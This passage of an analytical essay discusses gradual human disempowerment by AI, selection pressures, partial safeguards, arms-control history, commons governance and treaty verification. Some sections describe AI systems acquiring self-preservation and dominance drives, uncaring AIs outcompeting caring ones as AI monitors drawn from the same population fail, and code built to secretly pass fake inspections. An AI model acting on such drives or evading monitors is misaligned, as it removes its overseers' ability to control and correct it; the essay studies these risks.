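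Kulveit and his colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure land, energy or food. Their evidence is stronger for relative disempowerment. Several oil states give their citizens little political power but house and feed them generously. The argument also assumes that AI will eventually replace people in almost every role, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. People may notice the competitive pressure well before AI replaces them so widely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI.

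The most detailed case against the argument is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that wages may vanish, but points out that people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AIs earned wages, those might fall to subsistence because AIs are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which cultural products sold. Davidson also questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers warning them. They would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

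He thinks the story is convincing only if AI has the wrong goals or a small group of people ends up in charge. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that does what people want) is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His reply is little comfort to most people, but it matters a great deal to Assadi's question because a future steered by a few dominant people would still count as chosen.

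Davidson also makes the best case he can for the opposite view. In his scenario, there are around 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Using slightly misaligned AI brings a competitive advantage, and people adopt beliefs that excuse using it. Those who object use less AI and so control less and less of the economy. He found this more convincing than he had expected, which suggests that the number of competitors matters a lot.

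In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors said the key question was whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. Smarter diplomats might end an arms race, but they might also rush to be first to make threats they couldn't take back, or reject a compromise because they foresaw that it would eventually weaken their side. Nobody has much evidence yet about which is more likely.

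*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a formal model to examine when an AI would leave people as well off as they were before AI. Suppose that requires 10% of all resources. An AI that doesn't care about people, and that they can't hurt, will leave them that much only if it would lose more than 10% of its output without them. If it would lose only 5%, no deal leaves people as well off as before. Making the AI more powerful doesn't change this as long as it would still lose the same share of its output without people, because what it gains with them and without them grows in proportion. Mohseni proves this condition within the model, but assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable.

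After that point people depend on the AI's concern for them, and Mohseni asks whether selection would preserve it. Suppose a caring variety of AI leaves people 10% of its resources, while an uncaring variety keeps everything. If varieties spread in proportion to what they keep, the uncaring one will take over unless someone penalises it by more than 10% on average. Monitors who catch half of the uncaring AIs and confiscate 40% of their resources impose an average penalty of 20%, which is enough. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, they catch fewer offenders as the uncaring variety spreads. With these numbers, protection collapses once that variety makes up half the population. Proportional spread is another assumption, and it could fail if a developer retired misbehaving models quickly enough.

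### Could selection favour cooperation?

Selection has produced generosity as well as ruthlessness. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gives the example of foragers whose luck varies from day to day. A forager with a large catch gains little from eating the last of it, while a neighbour who caught nothing may starve. Foragers who share with each other survive the days when they catch nothing, and those who don't share die. Vallstrom expects cooperation to increase with wealth, because giving resources away reduces one's own welfare less when one has plenty. He argues that the same pressure would act on advanced AIs, and that old civilisations might see no point in settling whole galaxies.

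Some of the experiments he cites suggest a limit to this. When one player alone decides how much of a sum to give another, the share given tends to fall as the sum grows, and in some experiments people lie more readily when they stand to gain more. That fits his view that people are generous when little is at stake, but it also suggests that generosity would weaken where competition was fiercest, over territory or survival. Diminishing returns offer even less protection against agents that want expansion for its own sake, since each new star is worth as much to them as the one before. A few such agents would be enough to start Hanson's process if nobody stopped them.

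Sharing also benefits the forager because the neighbour may return the favour. By Mohseni's reasoning, an AI that no longer needed anything from people would lack that motive to share with them, however well it cooperated with other AIs. The members of Shulman's superorganisms would be extremely cooperative with one another, which would make the superorganisms formidable competitors. Vallstrom himself expects old societies to give way to advanced AIs because the AIs would be fitter. If those societies would have preferred to continue as they were, the result would still be an evolutionary future, even if cooperation prevailed among the AIs.

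Bostrom sees more hope in alliances. A struggle over resources would probably not pit all the eudaimonic agents against all the fitness-maximisers, because each side would have reasons to recruit from the other. If minds could prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, some eudaimonic agents might join the winning side on terms that protected them for good. Because these agents could bargain, unlike plants competing for sunlight, the usual ecological prediction that the less efficient kind dies out may not apply to them. But Bostrom regards such a permanent alliance as a kind of singleton, and he thinks war would be a wasteful and dangerous way to create one.

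The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AIs drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals, because people choose which systems to keep and can choose obedient, unaggressive ones even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry does accept, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), that blind selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works as well in computers as in living things.

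The comparison with breeding is a good reason to doubt that AIs will become selfish merely because companies compete to build them. It does much less to rule out Bostrom's world of work without play, whose inhabitants might be obedient. Breeders also compete for customers, and if customers paid for tireless AIs with no interests outside work, companies that insisted on giving theirs a love of music would sell fewer.

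## Why might partial safeguards fail?

A government could forbid its companies to sell tireless AIs with no interests outside work. Those companies would no longer have to undercut one another, but foreign firms could still make such AIs, and the country would have to compete with economies that used them. The ban would be a partial safeguard, because it stops some of the competition and leaves the rest alone. Several writers think that safeguards of this kind only postpone an evolutionary future. In steps, their argument goes like this:

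1. Some practices bring wealth, numbers or military strength to whoever adopts them, at the cost of something nearly everyone values.
2. A partial safeguard leaves someone free to adopt such a practice, at least some of the time.
3. The advantage lasts long enough to build up.
4. Those who hold back cannot stop the others from using what they gain.
5. No complete safeguard arrives first.

Therefore the practice eventually becomes dominant, and the safeguard only delays it. The second premise simply describes a partial safeguard. The other premises are claims about the world that may hold for one practice but not another.

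If the 100 herders who share a pasture draw up an agreement not to add cows, it could have four kinds of gap. One herder may refuse to sign. Everyone may sign and then compete by adding goats, which the agreement doesn't mention. The agreement may expire, and the herders may never manage to renew it. Or the officer they hire to enforce it may come to care more about income than about the pasture, and start selling exemptions. In that last case the agreement is still formally in force, so the herders may take a while to notice that it has failed.

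A partial safeguard doesn't always fail when competition moves elsewhere. If herders agree to limit their cows and then switch to goats, they gain nothing, because goats eat the same grass. But if they competed over who had the finest barn instead, the grass would recover.

### How fast a gap widens

A simple model gives a sense of how long a gap takes to matter, though its numbers are only an illustration. Say that actors who obey a safeguard start with wealth R₀, and those who don't start with U₀. Both groups grow, but the unrestrained grow faster by s a year. After t years,

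R / U = (R₀ / U₀) × e^(−st).

If the restrained start with 99% of everything, the two groups hold equal shares when st = ln 99, or about 4.6. That takes about 460 years if s is 1% a year, and about 4,600 years if s is 0.1%.

| Years | Unrestrained share, s = 1% | Unrestrained share, s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 460 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| 4,600 | nearly 100% | 50% |

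Recruiting more members helps surprisingly little. Persuading 99 of every 100 holdouts to join would cut the unrestrained share from 1% to 0.01%, but it would only double the delay, from about 460 years to about 920. Cutting the advantage of defecting to a tenth would multiply the delay by ten. A safeguard that can't cover everyone therefore does more good by reducing that advantage than by winning over most of the remaining holdouts.

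Suppose a rule binds everyone but has a 0.1% chance of lapsing each year. The chance that it is still in force falls to one half after about 693 years and to 1% after about 4,600. Assadi considers much longer periods, and notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

A safeguard can lapse without failing completely, as long as people can restore it each time. If a rule held for nine years out of every ten, an advantage of 1% in the unprotected years would average 0.1% over the decade. But those who did well out of the lapse will have a reason to block the rule's return, and more power to do so.

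### Battleships and cruisers, 1922–1936

The naval powers ran into all of these problems within fifteen years. They met in Washington in November 1921, largely because the three biggest, the United States, Britain and Japan, wanted to save money (Fanning 1994, *Peace and Disarmament*). The treaty they signed on 6 February 1922 limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. Its text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1924), set a total tonnage for each country and a maximum of 35,000 tons for any new capital ship.

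The treaty restricted cruisers, the next size down, much less. An article reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons, but a country could build as many cruisers as it liked. Navies soon had cruisers of very nearly 10,000 tons. According to *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982), designers wanted the most powerful ship that would escape the rules for capital ships, and people called the result the "Washington" cruiser.

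According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, a 1927 conference in Geneva tried to extend the limits and failed, partly because Britain insisted on having more cruisers than anyone else. By 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a cruiser-building race. They averted it at a 1930 conference in London, which set the cruiser limits below. The figures are from the Peace Economy Project, which points out that some of the new limits were higher than countries' existing fleets.

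| | Capital ships, 1922 (tons) | Cruisers, 1930 (tons) | Heavy cruisers, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 339,000 | 15 |
| United States | 525,000 | 323,500 | 18 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 208,850 | 12 |
| France | 175,000 | no agreed limit | no agreed limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | no agreed limit | no agreed limit |

France and Italy stayed outside the 1930 limits. Their rivalry with each other affected everyone because Britain had to watch both the Mediterranean and the oceans. The London treaty had an "escalator clause" that would have let Britain build more in such a case. Hall writes that Britain never used it because it feared upsetting its balance with the United States and Japan.

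Japan accepted the limits but evaded them. Its navy declared some cruisers at 10,000 tons that reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Its 1931 and 1934 building programmes included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the limits were to end.

Meanwhile, Japan's government was turning against the treaties. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi had pushed the London treaty through despite fierce opposition from the navy's chief of staff, Kanji Kato. Six weeks later, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died months afterward, and Kato's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy. Japan formally renounced the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. At a second London conference, which opened on 9 December 1935, Japan demanded a fleet as large as Britain's or America's. Both countries refused, and the Japanese delegates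 walked out on 15 January 1936. The treaty limits ended on 31 December 1936.

Hall thinks the breakdown showed the weakness of an arms limitation system that was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". The treaties still saved the United States $1 billion by President Herbert Hoover's estimate, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. They also slowed technical change. Hall judges that a capital ship or cruiser launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier.

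This history is better evidence that partial safeguards lapse than that countries win by abandoning them. American and British leaders did not try very hard to keep Japan within the naval limits, because they expected to win any arms race that followed, and Japan lost the war. The U.S. Naval Institute adds that the limits had led American admirals to rethink carriers, submarines and operations far from base, while Japan spent too much on giant battleships. Abandoning limits helps a country only if it has the resources to take advantage of doing so. Hall also believes that naval rivalry fuelled the First World War, but doubts that it fuelled the Second. If he is right, even a perfect naval treaty would not have addressed the most dangerous rivalries.

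### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom considered two ways to protect eudaimonic agents, which still care about music and parties, from fitness-maximisers, which care only about spreading. The first is to prevent fitness-maximisers from appearing. He thinks this could help only marginally, because some people already have such preferences and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. The second is to change the conditions of competition so that eudaimonic agents can compete successfully in at least part of the economy.

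A government might, for example, ban uploads from hiring specialist modules to do their thinking for them. Bostrom would rather tax the practice and subsidise minds that stay whole, because people could still use modules where they help most. Suppose, as before, that the fitness-maximisers' wealth grows by 3% a year and the eudaimonic agents' by 2%, and the two groups are equally rich. A yearly tax of 0.5% on the fitness-maximisers' wealth, paid to the eudaimonic agents, would let both groups grow by 2.5%. Bostrom would not try to eliminate all non-eudaimonic agents. Even property-owning robots that felt nothing might leave eudaimonic agents better off, if they increased total resources.

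This country might have a neighbour with no such tax, where everyone is a fitness-maximiser and wealth grows by 3% a year, compared with 2.5% in the taxing country. The tax protects eudaimonic agents from rivals at home, but selection would, in Bostrom's words, "simply reemerge at a higher level", between countries instead of individuals. If the neighbour starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it would catch up in about 920 years. The policy might fail much sooner, because a government that expects to be overtaken may drop the tax. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could keep the tax without falling behind a rival.

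The argument doesn't quite show that a singleton is necessary. Bostrom allows that a local power wouldn't fall behind if its policy happened to maximise output. A country with strong enough defences to safely ignore its neighbours could also keep its eudaimonic agents however rich the neighbours grew, although the neighbours might still take all the unclaimed resources. His conclusion is also less demanding than it sounds, because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Some of what Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination would probably qualify.

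A singleton would still have to prevent challenges from within, which would be hard over cosmic distances. Bostrom suggests that it could give every colonist it sends out a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It would also tighten its checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero, and it could put off settling space until it could do all this.

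A safeguard can be certain to fail eventually even if its yearly chance of failure approaches zero, because that chance may fall too slowly. Suppose the chance starts at 0.1% a year. If it halves every century, the safeguard has about an 87% chance of never failing. If it instead falls to half its starting value after 1,000 years, a third after 2,000, a quarter after 3,000 and so on, it still approaches zero, but the safeguard is certain to fail eventually.

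### Alexander's gardener

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) came to much the same conclusion as Bostrom. Moloch is his name for competition that nobody controls, after a god to whom ancient worshippers are said to have sacrificed children. In the traps he describes, people competing for one thing can get more of it by giving up something else they value. For example, a family with two incomes can outbid a family with one for a house near a good school. Once every family has two incomes, they all live in the same houses as before but have less time for their children.

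Alexander thinks this process has not yet taken everything from us because we have spare resources, because human bodies have physical limits, because firms and politicians must please customers and voters, and because people coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For instance, minds that can copy themselves will use up any surplus, and a coffee plantation with robot pickers does not need to attract workers. He thinks technology could greatly help people coordinate, but that it also creates untraceable ways of trading that no authority can stop, and that a superintelligence could override whatever people agreed. He expects our ability to coordinate to fall well short of what we will need.

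He also doesn't think coordination in one place is enough. A society might turn itself into a walled garden by banning dangerous technologies and making markets serve human interests, but it would still face foreign armies, ideas and goods. It could lose to them, start competing itself, or spend more and more on keeping them out. His answer is a "Gardener" with power over the whole universe, which he hopes will be a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

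The argument depends heavily on what the wall costs, and Alexander gives little reason to think that the cost must keep rising. A rich society could afford to spend 2% of its income on defence forever. If that share doubled every century, defence would take all of its income in less than 600 years. Whether the share holds steady or keeps rising depends on whether new technology favours defence or attack.

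Alexander's proposal also needs a gardener that competition cannot corrupt. Officials compete for jobs and politicians for votes, so governments fall into traps of their own. He considered monarchy as a way out, because a monarch has already won and doesn't have to sacrifice anything to stay ahead, but he worried about depending on one person's whims. In practice, monarchs also face competition, because they rely on generals and officials who could back someone else. An AI gardener would have the same weakness if anyone could replace or reprogram it.

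Enforcement takes information as well as force. One commenter on *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online conversation inspired by Alexander's essay, pointed out that Soviet rulers never got the output of goods to match the figures on paper, because they could not detect every trick. A gardener that judged people by measurable targets would have to solve the same problem.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that Alexander's story needs evidence about how uncompetitive goodness is, and about how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate anyway. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, is more hopeful and argues that niceness can triumph if people are 95% selfish rather than 100%.

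The shared pasture is a hard test for that claim. A herder who adds a cow gains 0.98, while the other herders lose 1.98 in total. A herder who gives other people's losses 5% of the weight of their own counts that loss as only about 0.1, so they add the cow. They would hold back only if they gave others' losses about half the weight of their own. But a little concern might be enough to make the neighbours report or shun an offender, since they lose far less by doing so than by giving up a cow. If the offender loses more than 0.98 from being shunned, everyone holds back.

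In Overcoming Bias' *Earth*, Hanson responded to Alexander with a different objection. He argued that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust cure for institutional rot, and that a gardener would end that competition.

### When a partial safeguard is enough

If the unrestrained have only a small advantage, the others have more time but are not safe. With an advantage of 0.1% a year, outsiders who start with 1% of the world's wealth still have less than 3% after a thousand years. That is plenty of time to find a better arrangement, but it only helps if someone looks for one.

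If the advantage is temporary, a partial safeguard may be enough. In the growth model, outsiders who start with 1% of the total reach half only when their yearly advantage, multiplied by the number of years it lasts, comes to about 4.6. A practice that brings 1% a year for 50 years adds only 0.5, which raises their share to 1.6%. This argument depends on different groups profiting from each new practice. If the same ruthless group adopts every new practice, its gains accumulate as though it had never lost its advantage. The argument also fails if technology stops changing.

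The restrained majority could also contain the outsiders. If refusing to trade with them slows their growth by more than 1% a year, it would more than cancel a 1% growth advantage. The majority has to act early, because outsiders who kept that advantage would have 2.7% of the total after one century but 17% after three. It must also be able to see what they are doing and agree on who pays to stop them, which is another collective action problem.

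Some outsiders would be hard to contain even while poor. Assadi suggests that a coalition with only 5% of the world's output might have significant leverage over the other 95% if it had nuclear weapons. Room to expand also matters, since outsiders who leave for other stars can keep growing for a very long time, rather than running out of land as they eventually would on an island.

Finally, a partial safeguard may last until a better one replaces it. The agreements on the ozone layer and nuclear non-proliferation have held for decades without settling everything between their members. Suppose a rule has a 0.1% chance each year of lapsing for good and a 0.2% chance of being replaced by a complete safeguard. If there are no outsiders, the complete safeguard comes first two times out of three. If outsiders will overtake everyone else after 460 years, the chance that it arrives in time is about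 50%. Reducing the outsiders' advantage to a tenth of its size raises the chance to about two-thirds again. Reducing it further makes almost no difference, because by then the main danger is that the rule will lapse.

The naval powers made one such improvement in 1930, when they extended their limits to cruisers. But the terms of the first treaty had made later ones harder to reach. Japan had accepted three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Hall calls this ratio a disastrous mistake, partly because it offended the Japanese and isolated the leaders who had supported it. A partial safeguard is more likely to lead to a better one if its members don't feel they have already given up too much.

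Some temporary measures would need the institution they are meant to wait for. One of the two people in *A Brief Chat on World Government* wanted to ban settlements on Mars until a world government could manage them, then realised that enforcing the ban would itself take a world government. A commenter replied that the delay might not matter, because a superintelligent AI built after people had spread to other stars could still bring the settlements under control. That might restore coordination, but competition could already have changed what the settlers wanted.

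## Could agreements or strong defences work without a world government?

Hardin likewise assumed that only a state could save his pasture, by managing it directly or by dividing it into private plots and enforcing the boundaries. The political economist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in 2009 for work showing that people have other options. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, objected that scholars were treating herders like the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoners can't change the rules a district attorney sets for them, but herders can talk to one another and make new ones.

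In her example, two herders each earn 10 units if both limit their herds, and nothing if neither does. If only one does, that herder loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. Without an enforceable agreement, both overgraze. If they sign a contract and each pay someone 1 unit to enforce it, both earn 9 units instead of nothing, without a state telling them how to run their pasture.

### The fishers of Alanya

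In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers in Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, were fighting over the best fishing sites, sometimes violently. After more than a decade of trial and error, they arrived at the system Ostrom describes. Every September they listed the eligible fishers and the usable sites, which they spaced so that no net blocked the fish from reaching the next one. They drew lots for starting sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day until May, so that everyone got a turn at the best sites.

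Monitoring took almost no effort. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site would arrive early and catch anyone else trying to use it. The others would take that fisher's side because they wanted the same protection on their own turns. They settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse. The SES Library case file *Alanya Coastal Fishery* adds that cheats faced social sanctions and sometimes threats of violence.

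Hardin's herders would find this hard to copy. When a neighbour adds a cow, each of the other 99 loses only 0.02 units and so has little reason to object. An intruder at Alanya deprived one particular person of a day at the best site, so that person had a strong reason to stop the intruder. Pollution of the atmosphere is more like the pasture, because the damage is spread across everyone.

Assadi uses Alanya to show that people can prevent overfishing without any outside power. But the rules Ostrom lists determine who fishes where, not how much anyone may catch, so they mainly ended a fight over sites. The fishers also had the support of a state. Turkish law gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and the mayor and the police kept a copy of the signed agreement. According to SES Library, these officials were unlikely to enforce it, but they would presumably have intervened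 if some fishers had started sinking the others' boats. The case file has no later data on how the system fared. Fishers elsewhere in Turkey, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, did overfish, according to SuperSummary's guide to Ostrom's book.

### From villages to states

Alanya is one of many successes. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes a satellite image of grassland across northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. About a tenth of the land was degraded in Mongolia, which had let its herders keep their traditional shared pastures. About three-quarters was degraded on the Russian side, where the state had imposed collective farms, and more than a third in China, which had tried collectives and then private allotments.

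They found that people are more likely to manage a resource well if they depend on it, care about its future and agree on how it works. It also helps if they can easily watch one another, trust one another a little to begin with, and are free to make their own rules. Some of this is true of states, which can make their own rules, deal with one another constantly, and number only about 200. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that the logic is fundamentally similar for local and global resources.

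But states have no higher government to back up their agreements. A treaty binds only those who accept it, so a country can refuse to join until the others offer it special privileges. Ostrom and colleagues add that rapid change makes old lessons less useful, and that people who ruined a local resource could often move elsewhere, which is impossible when the resource is the whole planet. They also warn that local institutions rarely cope well with war. This is especially important here because a state that gets ahead of its rivals can sometimes conquer them, whereas a fisher at Alanya couldn't use the profits from a good season to conquer the rest of the harbour.

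### Ozone and nuclear weapons

The most successful agreement between states is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that countries have ended over 99% of the production and use of the substances it controls. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, every country has ratified the protocol, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. At its worst in 2025, the Antarctic hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010 (WMO 2026).

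The Montreal Protocol gave countries financial and trade incentives to join. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes a fund that helps developing countries comply. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members. Industry also found substitutes for these chemicals. Scientists can detect violations by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. But this monitoring needs continued funding. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

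The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires much more. It lets five countries keep the nuclear weapons they already had, and every other member promises not to acquire any. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The five original powers have not disarmed. It is also hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because many countries had other reasons not to build a bomb, such as the cost or an American promise to defend them.

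The nuclear case is a better guide than the refrigerant case to whether states would give up practices that help them compete, because a country may lose a lot of power by giving up the bomb but loses almost none by giving up a refrigerant. The nuclear record is mixed, but it is encouraging that the states that stayed out of the treaty did not force everyone else to follow them. This may be because a bomb, unlike a lasting economic advantage, doesn't let holdouts steadily outgrow everyone else.

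### Why rational rivals fail to agree

War is the clearest case of rivals missing an agreement that would have been better for both, because even the winner would have preferred the same result without the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders don't settle on that result beforehand. In his example, two sides can agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

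More generally, suppose side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides shares c_A and c_B of the prize. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share of the prize lies between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

The range exists because war is costly, and it widens if one or both sides dislike risk. The next table keeps the $100 prize and the $20 costs but changes what the two sides believe or how much attacking first helps.

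| Situation | Value of war to each side | Peaceful splits that would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Even chances, and both sides know it | $30 | $31–$69 to $69–$31 |
| Each side thinks it has a 70% chance | $50 | Only an even split, and neither gains from it |
| Each side is sure it would win | $80 | None |
| Whoever attacks first has a 60% chance | $40 if it attacks first | $41–$59 to $59–$41 |
| Whoever attacks first has a 75% chance | $55 if it attacks first | None |
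| Whoever attacks first has a 30% chance | $10 if it attacks first | $11–$89 to $89–$11 |

If two sides each believe they have a 70% chance of winning a war against the other, at least one of them is wrong. Talking may not correct the mistake, because each side has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it, so neither can simply believe the other. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan before their war of 1904. Russia's leaders refused to make real concessions because they did not think Japan would dare to attack. Japan knew its army was better than they thought, but it could not persuade them by saying so, and revealing its plan to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

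Rivals who agree about everything may still fight if they can't commit to a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. The same problem arises in the table when the attacker has a 75% chance. Both sides would still do better by sharing the money than by fighting, but either could do even better by striking first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often so large, and thinks they usually make war more likely by narrowing the range of possible deals.

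He thinks fear of future weakness matters more in practice. Suppose $100 is at stake this year and another $100 next year, and whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. B has a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance next year. After the $20 cost of fighting, war next year would be worth 0.2 × $100 − $20 = $0 to B, so A could then demand the entire $100. War now is worth 0.7 × $200 − $20 = $120 to B, so B fights even if A offers it all of this year's money. Both would prefer a deal that gave B $65 each year, because B would get $130 instead of $120 and A would get $70 instead of $40. But nothing would stop A from breaking the deal once it became stronger.

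Powell (2006) connects this and several other commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. If so, rivals should cope more easily with an advantage of 1% a year than with a sudden technological lead, because the slower shift leaves time to renegotiate.

Fearon deliberately leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who make other people bear the costs of war. Assadi thinks that Europe's rulers might have avoided the First World War if they had understood how destructive it would be, and that AI assistants might help future leaders foresee such outcomes. But better foresight would not solve the commitment problem, since side B in the last example fights because it can see what will happen next year.

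### Making promises believable

A country may want to show its rivals that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without revealing where they are. Assadi suggests that future technology might make this possible. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. On Hear This Idea, Assadi also imagined that weapons inspectors could provide this assurance if they had the reputation of the Red Cross, which most countries allow to work on their territory in wartime because they don't think it is spying on them. He did not think the International Atomic Energy Agency had earned that kind of trust.

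Selective verification of this kind would partly solve the problem of private information. A cryptographic proof only verifies data, so someone would still have to check that the data matched the real weapons. It could not show how determined a leader was, unless someone also invented a reliable lie detector. Knowing what a rival has now also would not stop the rival from breaking a promise later.

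Escrow can discourage countries from breaking their promises. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit large sums with a third party and lose the money if they don't comply. The same arrangement could secure a peace treaty. Suppose a country would gain $10 billion by cheating, would keep that gain even if exposed, and has a 50% chance of exposure. It will comply only if it has deposited more than $20 billion. Better monitoring therefore reduces the deposit needed.

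Assadi's nearest historical example is the joint body that Iran and the United States created after the Iranian revolution. It settled claims using a pool of frozen Iranian assets, and he recalls that it resolved more than 90% of them. This case was easier than most would be, because the money was already in American banks and Iran didn't have to volunteer it. Two great powers would need to find a holder they both trusted. Assadi mentions cryptographic escrow that no single party controls, though its main users at present are criminals. No deposit, however large, would deter a state that expects cheating to give it power over whoever holds the money.

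Rivals might instead jointly build a machine that enforced their agreement automatically. Bostrom and Shulman have called such machines "treaty bots". Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design, and the 2015 Underhanded C Contest is a good reason to doubt that they could be. The contest invited programmers to write C code that looked harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaved. That year the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on a scenario in which two countries inspect each other's dismantled warheads. The program had to compare measurements of an object with those of a trusted reference and output only yes or no, so that it revealed no design secrets.

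Contestants had to make this program accept fakes, which would let a country claim credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. The winning entry worked properly in tests, but during a real inspection it changed the number of bytes it analysed, so an object containing very little fissile material could pass as a warhead.

The contest shows that such tricks are possible, but not that they would usually survive years of scrutiny by a suspicious government. C also makes it unusually easy to hide things. Some other languages allow a formal proof that a program meets its specification, and the winning trick might not have worked in one of those. Assadi credits this point to Lennart Heim, who added that the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved. A treaty that depends on shared code has to withstand the best attempt at deception, so one clever entry matters more than many clumsy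 ones.

Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could show one another their code and rewrite themselves so that they had to keep their promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because if those AIs resemble much larger versions of current systems, their code may be little more transparent to them than our brains are to us. Future technology might also favour deception, and he thinks it is too early to be very confident either way.

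### Wanting the same things

Rivals would have less need for enforcement if they had less to fight about. Assadi considers the idea, taken largely from Ben Garfinkel, that people will become less willing to take risks for more wealth as they grow richer. Suppose each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to their welfare. They could attack an equally rich neighbour, with a 60% chance of taking all the neighbour's money and a 40% chance of being left with only $500. If both have $1,000, the attacker would either gain or lose one doubling, so the odds favour attacking. If both have $1 billion, the attacker would risk losing about 21 doublings to gain one.

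This works only for people who get tired of wealth. Assadi points out that they tire of it because of present-day psychology, which might change, perhaps through competition itself.

Assadi also sees some hope of resolving disagreements about things other than people's own consumption. Much political conflict is about facts. Two people who disagree about a tax may both want high employment and differ only over what the tax would do, so better evidence could bring them to agree. If there are moral truths that people can discover, they may eventually agree on those as they do on physics. Even if there are none, everyone might reach the same values after enough careful reflection. Assadi doubts this last possibility, because he sees no reason why there should be only one right way to reflect, or why everyone who followed it should reach the same values.

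Shared culture can't be relied on to keep the peace instead. Hanson thinks the world's elites have become more alike, but Assadi replied that several of Europe's ruling families were closely related through Queen Victoria when their countries went to war in 1914. Very different preferences can sometimes make peace easier than similar ones. Two neighbours who want the same province have more to fight about than two peoples when one wants only its own valley and the other wants only distant stars.

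In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to share the right moral view and act on it. They see more promise in trade between groups with different values, though they worry that some groups would make destructive threats to get a better bargain. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the United States has good reason to share the benefits of very advanced AI, because getting 80% of those very large benefits is much better than having an 80% chance of getting them all. That is true for anyone who would be nearly satisfied with 80%, but someone who valued every additional share equally would see no difference between the two, apart from the losses from the contest.

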